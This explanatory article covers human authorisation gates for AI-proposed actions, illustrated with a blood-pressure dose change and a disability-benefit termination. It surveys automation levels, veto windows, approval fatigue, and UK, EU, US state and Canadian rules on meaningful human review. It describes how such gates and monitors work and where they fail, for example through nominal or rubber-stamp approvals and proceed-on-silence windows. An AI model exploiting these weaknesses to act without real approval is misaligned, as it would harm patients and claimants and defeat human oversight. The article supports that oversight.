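# Requiring human authorisation before an AI-proposed clinical or rights-affecting action is carried out

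## What an authorisation gate is

An authorisation gate is a barrier, partly technical and partly organisational, that keeps an AI system's proposed action from taking effect until a named person approves it. Such gates are useful in hospitals and public agencies where an AI system can act as well as supply information, for example by changing a drug dose, cancelling a payment or refusing an application, and where a mistake would injure a patient or deprive someone of something they have a right to. A proposal is an action that the system has put forward but nobody has yet carried out. The reviewer is the person whose approval the gate requires. The affected person is the patient, claimant or applicant on whom the action falls.

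Human authorisation has become a practical issue because AI systems are taking over steps that clinicians used to perform. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, an interviewee named Vakili reserves the term "clinical AI" for work that once took place in an encounter with a licensed clinician, such as starting a drug, stopping one or adjusting a dose. Utah approved three further health AI pilots in October 2026. These could ultimately lead to AI providing care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

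### Two cases

Suppose a woman of 67 takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, every day. A cuff at home sends her readings to a clinic, and over two weeks they average 152/90, which is too high. An AI system at the clinic proposes raising the dose to 10 mg, and her physician reviews the proposal. Too strong a dose could make her dizzy and cause a fall, while blood pressure that stays high for years raises her risk of a stroke.

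In the other case, a 45-year-old man with a spinal condition pays his rent with a monthly disability benefit. An AI system at the benefit agency compares his file with the eligibility rules, finds a medical report that mentions improvement, and proposes ending the benefit from next month. A caseworker reviews the proposal. If the system has misread the report, the man may lose his home before anybody corrects the error.

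The patient will probably be better off if a correct proposal goes through quickly, but the claimant is worse off under even a correct proposal and so benefits from every week of delay.

### From proposal to execution

A gated action passes through four steps. The AI system first writes a proposal specific enough to carry out: this patient, this drug, 10 mg in place of 5, from this date. The reviewer examines it together with the evidence behind it. The reviewer then authorises the proposal, changes it or refuses it. Only after an authorisation does the prescribing or payment system execute the action. Review and authorisation are separate steps because a person can easily do the one without the other, and a click given without any real look at the case is a nominal approval. (An approval needs authority, information, time and freedom to refuse before it counts as valid.)

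This sequence is a gate because the system that proposes an action cannot execute it. In the blood pressure case, the AI system can add an entry to the physician's queue but cannot write to the prescription record. If the same software account could also issue prescriptions and was merely instructed to wait, only the system's compliance with that instruction would keep the new dose from reaching the pharmacy. Accounts departments apply the same principle when one clerk prepares a payment and another releases it.

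In some medical settings, a supervising physician must co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that nurse practitioners or junior doctors propose. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends that practice to g-AMIE, an AI system Google built to interview patients by text. The system may collect a history but may not give individualised medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. A separate software agent checks each reply and removes any such advice. When the system has enough information, it ends the conversation and writes a structured note, with an assessment and a plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews these alongside the full transcript, edits them as needed, and either signs off on the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.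 The patient does not learn the diagnosis or the plan until the physician signs off.

In one g-AMIE output that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce, the note did not mention that the patient's next steps might require hospital care, so the reviewing physician would have had to notice the omission. The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. The final decisions were better when g-AMIE had prepared the case than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians had done so under the same ban on advice. The comparison probably favours g-AMIE because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the workflow around it and clinicians do not normally work that way. The study does show that a physician can authorise advice hours after the interview, without sitting in on it.

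### What happens when the reviewer is silent

A reviewer may also fail to answer, perhaps because she is on leave or has two hundred other proposals in the queue. Under hold on silence, the system does not carry out a proposal that nobody has answered. Under proceed on silence, it carries out the proposal unless the reviewer stops it within a set period, called the veto window. Choosing between these rules is the central problem in designing a gate, and each has drawbacks.

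The distinction is much older than current AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could direct underwater vehicles and robot arms remotely, and set out ten levels of automation for dividing the work between operator and computer. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reprint a later wording of the list. The middle levels, which matter here, fall between level 1, where the human does everything, and level 10, where the computer acts without regard to the human.

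| Level | What the machine does | Effect of silence | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens | Advice |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Nothing happens, and the proposal stays open | Hold on silence |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The action goes ahead | Proceed on silence |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The action has already happened | Notice after the fact |

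Level 5 is an authorisation gate in the strict sense. At level 6, the gate lasts only as long as the veto window. For example, an agency might give a caseworker ten days to decide whether to end a benefit, with the software ending it on the eleventh day if the caseworker has not decided. The caseworker may see the same screen and buttons at either level, so anyone judging such a system has to find out what the software does when the caseworker does not respond in time.

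Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use different terms, "management by consent" and "management by exception". *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, defines management by consent as an arrangement in which the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit consent. For example, the Airbus A320's flight management system does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an action to enable it. Under management by exception, the automation can start actions on its own.

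Management by consent closely matches "hold on silence". Management by exception is broader than "proceed on silence" because it also includes level 7 arrangements, in which nobody hears of an action beforehand. Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to factory management, and to Frederick Taylor's advice in 1911 that a manager should read only condensed reports in which an assistant has marked the unusually good and unusually bad results. Such a manager never sees an ordinary case, whereas a caseworker with a veto window is notified of every proposal. This gives the claimant more protection, provided the caseworker has time to read the proposals.

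The pilots in the survey strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey recorded opinions about automation, and performance can differ. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 pilots to fly descents in which the automation needed their consent. The pilots often missed conflicts in the proposed actions and so let those actions proceed. Hold on silence, where the action waits until a person answers, therefore does not ensure that the person understood what they were approving.

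The debate on autonomous weapons distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must start the action, from a human "on the loop", who may abort it. In AI more generally, "human in the loop" has come to include people who help train a model, so the phrase alone does not establish whether an action goes ahead if the human does not respond.

### Advice, stop buttons and appeals

Many products that pair a clinician with an AI system have no gate. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a tool that recommends blood pressure drugs, in response to control rates that often fall below 40% in underserved regions. HLTH (2025) reports that the tool predicts how likely a patient is to reach control and shows combinations of drug and dose for the clinician to consider. The tool only gives advice, so a physician who agrees with a suggestion writes the prescription herself, and a suggestion she ignores lapses. As described,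 the tool cannot send orders to the pharmacy, so a gate would have nothing to block. At a gate, the order is already complete, one click releases it, and an unanswered proposal stays in the queue until somebody deals with it. Connecting the tool to the prescribing system would turn its suggestions into proposals, and the clinic would then need a gate.

Product descriptions can leave unclear whether a clinician approves each action before it is carried out. Cadence makes HypertensionOS, software for starting and adjusting blood pressure drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration has admitted it to a pilot programme without approving it or judging its safety. Cadence (2026) calls the software "clinician-supervised" and "protocol-bound", and writes that it helps carry out routine steps when predefined eligibility criteria and safety checks are met. This could describe a physician who approves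 each dose change, or one who approves a standing protocol (written permission in advance for a class of changes) and afterwards reviews only unusual patients. The company's remark that clinicians can concentrate on exceptions suggests a standing protocol, but its announcement does not specify which arrangement applies.

Monitoring with a stop button differs from a gate because the action starts before the human does anything. The monitor also has to notice that a decision is needed, whereas a reviewer at a gate is asked about one stated action. Dekker and Woods put working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers who stepped in early found it hard to justify the intervention, and those who waited had to take over a situation that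 was already getting worse. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell whether the machinery was already correcting a fault and, as a result, often let faults grow. A stop button is even less useful when the action is over in an instant, as when a benefit is cancelled.

Developers of AI agents, which are systems that act through other software, mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes three common patterns: approval before every potentially consequential action, review of the results afterwards, and triggers that halt the agent when it meets a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. Approval before execution is a gate, but review afterwards is one only if the system holds the result back until the review is complete. Triggers create a gate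 only for the actions that set them off, so the protection depends on how well the signals detect risk. For example, an agent that stops only when its confidence is low would end the man's disability benefit without review if it was confident but wrong.

An appeal comes later still, and the affected person has to start it. The claimant must learn that his payment has ended, work out why, and file in time, perhaps while already behind with the rent. If he wins, he may get the money back but not necessarily a flat he has lost in the meantime. An agency needs appeals as well as the gate, because a caseworker will sometimes approve a wrong proposal.

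### The reviewer's approval and the patient's consent

In "management by consent", "consent" means the operator's permission to the machine. In medicine, it usually means the patient's own agreement to treatment after learning its purpose, possible effects and alternatives. A physician who approves 10 mg of amlodipine judges that the dose suits the patient and takes responsibility for that judgment, but does not consent on the patient's behalf. The patient may prefer to try eating less salt first, or may not want the drug again after having swollen ankles on a higher dose years ago.

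The blood pressure case therefore needs approval from both the physician and the patient, and a clinic can easily build a gate that requires only one of them. If the physician's click sends the order straight to the pharmacy, the patient may not learn of the change until she opens the box. In the g-AMIE design, the physician authorises sending advice, which the patient can then accept or decline. A patient can also agree in advance to a range of adjustments, but the agreement must be her own.

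Ending a benefit has no exact counterpart to this, because the agency does not need the claimant's agreement. The claimant still needs notice, a chance to answer the evidence, and a right to appeal, and the caseworker's approval does not replace any of these.

### The safe interim state

The safe interim state is the condition in which the clinic or agency keeps the affected person until somebody decides on the proposal. In the blood pressure case, the woman goes on taking her present dose of 5 mg. In the benefit case, the present payment continues each month. People who object that a gate would "leave patients untreated" or "cut people off" while a reviewer is away have usually confused holding a proposed change with stopping the existing treatment or payment.

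The objection does hold if nobody has built the interim state. In many prescribing systems, a dose change consists of two orders, one that ends the old dose and one that starts the new. Blocking only the new order would leave the woman with no drug, so the gate has to hold both. Her existing prescription may also run out during the wait, in which case the clinic must renew it at 5 mg. Similarly, if the man's benefit award has a fixed end date, his payments could stop while the proposal is still unanswered, so the agency has to extend the award for as long as the review lasts. Suspending payment "pending review" would carry out most of the AI system's proposal without authorisation.

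An interim state is also safe only for a certain time and against certain dangers. A few more days at 152/90 add little to the woman's risk, but a year would add much more. If the agency later finds the man ineligible, he may have to repay the money he received in the meantime. Sometimes the present treatment is itself the danger. Suppose the woman's readings had fallen to 88/50, she had nearly fainted twice, and the AI system had proposed stopping the drug. Keeping her on the present dose until the physician returned from leave would be the worst choice. For such proposals the clinic needs a different interim state, such as a nurse's call within the hour and a standing protocol that allows the nurse to tell her to skip the next tablet.

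## Deciding which actions need prior human approval

An AI system in a busy clinic may propose hundreds of actions a day, most of them as harmless as an appointment reminder. A physician who had to approve every one would soon approve them without reading them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this approval fatigue and contrast it with the opposite risk, that a system which rarely stops for approval will do irreversible damage. The designer therefore has to decide, for each type of action, whether a person must approve it beforehand.

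Huang and Zhou propose that software sort actions in a fixed order. It first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then carries out anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person for approval. An unforeseen action, such as one added by a software update, therefore waits for approval. If the designer had listed only the actions that need approval, the software would have carried out the unforeseen action without it.

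### Tests for each type of action

Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they would do if wrong. For clinical and rights-affecting actions, a designer also needs to ask how soon the harm would occur, whether the action takes away a right, and whether a later appeal could repair the damage.

Severity is the harm a wrong proposal would do if it were carried out. Ten milligrams of amlodipine may only give the 67-year-old woman swollen ankles, but it could also make her faint and break a hip. If the agency wrongly ends the man's disability benefit, he loses the money for his rent. The same action can be much riskier for some people than for others. A dose increase is more dangerous for a frail patient of 85 than for a fit one of 50, so a designer may need to treat the two as different types of action.

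Designers easily misjudge whether an action is reversible because they consider whether the record can be corrected and overlook harm to the person. A clinic can change a dose from 10 mg back to 5 mg in seconds, but the patient may already have fallen and broken a hip. An agency can reinstate a payment with one entry, but the recipient may already have been evicted.

How quickly an error causes harm matters because a slower one leaves more time for somebody to notice it. Amlodipine takes about a week to reach a steady level in the blood after a dose change, so the woman's home readings may show that her blood pressure is falling too far while there is still time to act. An insulin overdose can be dangerous within hours, and monitoring may catch it too late.

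The effect on rights needs its own test because an agency can wrong someone without injuring him. Even if the man had enough savings to manage easily for a month without the payment, the agency would still have taken away something the law entitles him to, on evidence nobody had examined. An appeal that ends in a back payment can repair that loss, but not the loss of a flat. The patient has no real equivalent of an appeal, because a complaint to the clinic can't undo a fracture.

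| Proposed action | Serious harm if wrong | Can a later correction repair it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an appointment reminder with fixed wording | A missed appointment | Usually | No gate |
| Continue a benefit after a routine check | An overpayment | Mostly, though repaying it can cause hardship | No gate, with sample checks |
| Raise amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg | A faint and a broken hip | The dose can go back down, but the fracture remains | Gate, or a standing protocol for low-risk patients |
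| Delete an allergy from a patient's record | A severe reaction to a later prescription | No | Gate |
| End a disability benefit | Loss of a home | Only in part | Gate every time |

Some actions in the table are more dangerous than their names suggest. Deleting an allergy is one of them, because prescribing software relies on the allergy list to warn physicians about unsafe drugs. The reminder is harmless only while its wording is fixed. If the AI system wrote the text, it might name an HIV drug in a message that appears on a phone the patient shares with her family, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

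### When a gate is worth its cost

These tests identify the actions that could do serious harm, but a gate also has costs. A simple inequality puts the two together. A gate is worth having when

**e × H × c > R + D + S**

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *H* is the harm a wrong one does if it goes ahead, and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. On the right, *R* is the cost of reviewing one proposal, *D* is the average cost of the delay, and *S* is the average cost of good proposals that the reviewer stops by mistake.

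In an example with invented figures, the benefit agency's AI system proposes ending 1,000 awards a year, and 50 of these proposals (5%) are wrong. Each wrongful termination does £8,000 of harm in rent arrears, emergency housing and distress. If caseworkers catch half of the wrong proposals, requiring their approval prevents 25 wrongful terminations and £200,000 of harm a year, or £200 per proposal.

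Each review costs £20 in caseworker time. While proposals wait, the agency pays an average of £60 more per case to people who turn out to be ineligible. Caseworkers also mistakenly stop 38 of the 950 correct proposals (4%). Each mistake costs the agency £1,500 in further payments, which comes to £57 per proposal when averaged over all proposals. The costs total £137 per proposal, and the gate's benefits exceed them by £63.

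The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The gate breaks even when caseworkers catch about 34% of wrong proposals, and at 30% it would cost more than it saved. A designer who assumes that reviewers catch nearly everything will therefore overvalue the gate. Olson and Sarter's experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption, because pilots let conflicting actions through after being asked for consent. The catch rate also depends on what else caseworkers have to review. Requiring approval for reminder messages would add little protection and could make caseworkers less careful with the terminations.

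The calculation also depends on whose losses the designer counts. Of the £137, £117 goes to claimants, which is a loss to the agency's budget but a gain to them. If the designer counts only the £20 of staff time, a catch rate of just over 5% is enough to justify the gate. In the blood pressure case, delaying a correct dose increase leaves the patient worse off, with no offsetting gain.

An action that fails the inequality may still be unsafe to automate. In the example, the expected harm without a gate is £400 per proposal, whatever the caseworkers' catch rate. If they caught only 10% of the errors, the agency should improve the review or stop the AI system from making such proposals. Removing the gate would save £137 per proposal in costs, but claimants would bear all the errors. The law determines whether a person has a right to a human decision, regardless of whether the inequality holds.

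### UK law: significant decisions

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which cover automated decisions about people. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant effect". It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

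The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) interprets these definitions in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Approving or refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so ending the man's payments is clearly a significant decision. The ICO also lists access to medical interventions among the effects on health that an organisation should consider, so the dose change is probably significant too. A video service's recommendations are not usually significant decisions. Software that applies a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision. Software that sends a reminder three days before every appointment would not be making one either.

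Some types of decision are significant for a few people and trivial for the rest. If an organisation cannot confidently identify the people significantly affected, the ICO advises it to protect everyone.

UK law does not automatically require prior human approval for a significant decision. In general, an organisation may leave such a decision to software if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. All of this can happen after the action. The ICO describes the change in the law as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

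The rule is stricter for sensitive categories of data, including the health data in both running cases. Article 22B bars a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A benefit agency with suitable legislation might meet the second condition. If it meets neither, it needs a person to be meaningfully involved in the decision.

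According to the ICO, the human reviewer has to act before the decision takes effect, while they can still change the outcome. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful depends partly on their authority, training and access to the relevant facts.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has a looser definition for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A veto window would probably keep a decision outside that definition even if nobody used it. Article 22A, however, depends on whether a human was actually involved. If the man's benefit ended on the eleventh day because the caseworker never opened his file, the agency would find it hard to argue that a human had taken part.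 Proceeding on silence therefore carries a legal risk in the UK that holding on silence avoids.

Parts of this could change. The ICO's guidance is a consultation draft, and the older version stays available until the new one is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect.

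### EU law: when a score is already the decision

The EU GDPR keeps the stricter default. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called this a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Further limits apply to health data.

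The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights organisation.

The CJEU case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

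The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

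The ruling means that having a person approve the last step may not be enough. Suppose the benefit agency buys a score from a contractor that estimates how likely each claimant is to be ineligible, and its caseworkers end the award of almost every claimant who scores above 80. The contractor's calculation may then count as the decision under Article 22, even though a caseworker approves the outcome afterwards. The agency could give caseworkers the medical report along with the score, and enough time and authority to reach a different conclusion. If caseworkers cannot examine the evidence, a qualified person has to review the assessment before they receive the score.

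The ruling's reasoning may not apply fully to an agency that runs its own system, because the CJEU stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection where three parties are involved. The court also relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A high rate of agreement is ambiguous too. If caseworkers accept 97% of proposals, they may be deferring to the system, or the system may be right 97% of the time. An agency can tell the difference only by examining how caseworkers handle the proposals that are wrong.

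### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the organisations that use them. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence), override an output, and stop the system safely.

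None of this creates a general duty to approve actions in advance. A benefits system with a good override and a stop button could in principle satisfy Article 14 even if it acted unless someone objected, though GDPR Article 22 might still prohibit it. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. Before anyone acts on such a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. This rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

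Requiring human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's examples for *Essential Services* class an AI system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a case handler receives the recommendation. A system that flags sickness benefit claims for a human to investigate is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. A tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt, provided the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. The man's agency could therefore reduce its duties by limiting the software to summaries, but a system that proposes ending his benefit would be high-risk.

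These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

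High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefit agency that installs its system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

The blood pressure system would probably count as a medical device, so the August 2028 date would apply. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reported that the political agreement behind the July regulation left such devices in the high-risk category. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules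 later. A clinic planning an approval gate should therefore not rely on the AI Act to require one.

### Rules that gate only refusals

Several American states take a narrower approach and require a human decision only when the outcome is bad for the patient. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can still let software approve a request immediately.

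Georgia has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Insurers may use AI to automate tasks and take part in decisions, but the AI may not issue an adverse determination until a qualified human has completed a review involving a clinical peer, and it cannot override that clinician's judgment. The law does not require insurers to tell patients or their doctors that they use AI.

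The argument for requiring human approval only for refusals is that the two kinds of error harm different parties. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for it and so has a strong reason to find and fix the fault. If it wrongly refuses the scan, the patient may go without a diagnosis while the insurer saves money. Software that refuses a scan also overrules the physician who requested it, who has usually examined the patient. Having a person review approvals as well would make patients wait for care that nobody disputes.

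By including "delay" and "modify", California's rule closes two obvious loopholes. Without these words, an insurer's software could leave a request unanswered indefinitely, or approve six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor had asked for twenty. But a clinician who sees only the requests that software declined to approve may assume that most deserve refusal, which would put her in much the same position as a bank employee looking at a low SCHUFA score.

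A one-sided rule works well in the benefit case, where the agency can let software continue payments and require a caseworker to approve every reduction or termination. It is a poor fit for the blood pressure case because neither choice is reliably safer. Raising the dose could cause a fall, and leaving it alone could contribute to a stroke. Even in the benefit case, an approval can cause harm if the agency grants a benefit wrongly and later demands the money back.

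UK law contains both approaches. Article 22A covers favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, so automatically granting a benefit is also a significant decision. For police and other law enforcement bodies, section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018 (inserted by the 2025 Act) treats a decision as significant only if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect.

### Canada's four levels

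Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and has since been revised, comes closest to turning the designer's tests into law. Before a federal department puts a system into use, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The levels reflect the likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long that effect lasts, and whether it is reversible.

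| Level | Likely impact | Duration and reversibility | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | A human |

A Canadian federal system that ended disability benefits would probably be rated level III or IV, so a person would have to make the final decision. A UK agency with suitable legislation might lawfully automate the same termination and let the recipient challenge it afterwards. The Canadian approach does not require human review of small, easily corrected decisions, which leaves reviewers more time for serious ones.

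The main drawback of rating a system as a whole is that its actions can differ widely in their effects. One benefits system may correct addresses, adjust payments by a few dollars and end awards. If the department rates the system by its typical action, terminations may go ahead without human review. If it rates the system by its most serious action, caseworkers must approve every small adjustment. The department can avoid this problem by assessing terminations as a separate system, with its own rating and approval requirement.

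## What makes an approval valid

A caseworker can release a proposal with one click without looking at the case, so the agency has to decide which clicks count as valid authorisation. For the man whose disability benefit is at stake, eight conditions cover most of what could go wrong. If any of them is not met, the proposal should stay on hold.

1. An identified person with authority gives the approval. If "the casework team" approves from a shared account, nobody can later establish who ended the award or whether that person was entitled to.
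2. She is competent in both the subject and the system. She has to judge what "improved mobility" in a spinal report implies about working, and she has to know if the software reads only the most recent report.
3. She has the relevant information. This includes the medical report itself, because a summary written by a system that misread the report will repeat the mistake.
4. She has enough time. If she has two minutes for a twelve-page report, she can only trust the proposal.
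5. She is free to refuse or change the proposal. If she cannot realistically say no, her yes carries no information about the case.
6. She approves by an affirmative act, such as a signature or a click. Silence could mean that she agrees or that she is on leave.
7. She gives her attention to this case. The error is in this man's file, and reading other people's files will not reveal it.
8. She approves before the payment stops. Afterwards she can only try to repair the damage.

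The sixth condition requires the reviewer to approve the proposal explicitly, for example with a click. Under proceed on silence, a conscientious caseworker could read the whole file, agree with the proposal and let the veto window run out. Her review would be as good as one that ended in a click, but the agency could not distinguish her file from one that nobody had opened. Clicking takes a careful reviewer about a second, and requiring it stops every proposal that no reviewer has reached. It does not prevent careless clicks, so the other conditions are also necessary.

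### The UK and Utah definitions

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), EU data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017, before the current generation of AI systems, that required human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Two drafts from 2026 are more specific.

Draft guidance published in March 2026 by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training and qualifications, and take into account the data and factors behind it. The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system does not count either, because that work ends long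 before the system makes a decision about a particular person. But software can do much of the preparation. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

The consultation on this draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). An ICO report on advertising technology, dated 13 November, still describes the regulator's work on automated decision-making and a code of practice as forthcoming (ICO, 2026).

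Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft on 24 November 2026 for the state's 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the Office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) says the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides.

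| Class | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Prepares notes or possible diagnoses, and leaves every clinical action to the "affirmative decision" of a licensed provider |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" |

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which brings regular audits. Meaningful review is therefore an important boundary. Under the draft, it means that a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements do not qualify:

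- reviewing some of the outputs and not the rest
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- verifying merely that the software worked or that somebody filled in every field of a form
- giving the clinician a chance to stop an output that otherwise proceeds
- relying on a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow her to judge each output properly.

Under the fourth item, letting an action proceed because no one objected does not count as review. A clinic that let the blood pressure system raise doses unless a physician objected within 24 hours could not describe the system as assistive, regardless of how many physicians monitored the queue.

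The two drafts compare with the eight conditions as follows.

| Condition | UK draft guidance | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identified person with authority | Authority to alter the decision | A licensed provider with authority over the output |
| Competence | Training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | A professional licence |
| Information | The reviewer takes the relevant data into account | Too little information disqualifies the review |
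| Time | Not among the five criteria | Too little time, or too many outputs, disqualifies the review |
| Freedom to refuse | Discretion to alter the decision | Authority to change or reject the output |
| Affirmative act | Involvement must be "active" | An output that proceeds unless stopped does not qualify |
| Attention to this case | Required for every decision | Required for each individual, so samples do not qualify |
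| Timing | Before the organisation applies the decision | Before the output reaches the patient |

Accounts of what makes an approval valid differ most on competence and time. A licensed physician knows how amlodipine works but may not know that the AI system ignores days with no home blood pressure reading. Someone trained on the system may know this but be unable to judge the dose. A clinic should require both kinds of knowledge.

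Because Utah explicitly takes workload into account, a system could change class without any change to its software. Suppose a physician properly reviews 30 proposals a day, and the clinic then enrols enough patients to send her 300. Her review may no longer be meaningful, and if so, the system would no longer fit the assistive class. A hospital would have to monitor its staffing as well as its software to know which rules apply.

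If the human review is not valid, a system in Utah would need an agreement with the state, while in the UK the decision would count as solely automated, which the law often allows.

### The recruiter and the red candidates

The UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator engaged with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to read the answers of low scorers.

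The ICO illustrates this with a manager whose software rates each candidate red, amber or green and supplies the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated decisions because the manager rubber-stamped them.

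Most of the eight conditions hold here. The manager has authority, training, access to the answers and freedom to choose a red candidate, and rejects each one by a deliberate act. Only attention is clearly missing, and only for the red candidates, whom the software rated lowest. The same manager may have made valid decisions about the green candidates that afternoon. An organisation therefore cannot show that its approvals are valid by describing its process in general terms.

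A quick review can be valid. If a driving job requires a lorry licence and a candidate has written that she does not have one, the manager can read the decisive fact in three seconds. The manager in the ICO's example had looked at a colour showing the software's conclusion and had not considered the reasons for it. In the ICO's contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and responses, with CVs also to hand, before deciding. That is meaningful involvement even if the recruiter follows most of the software's rankings.

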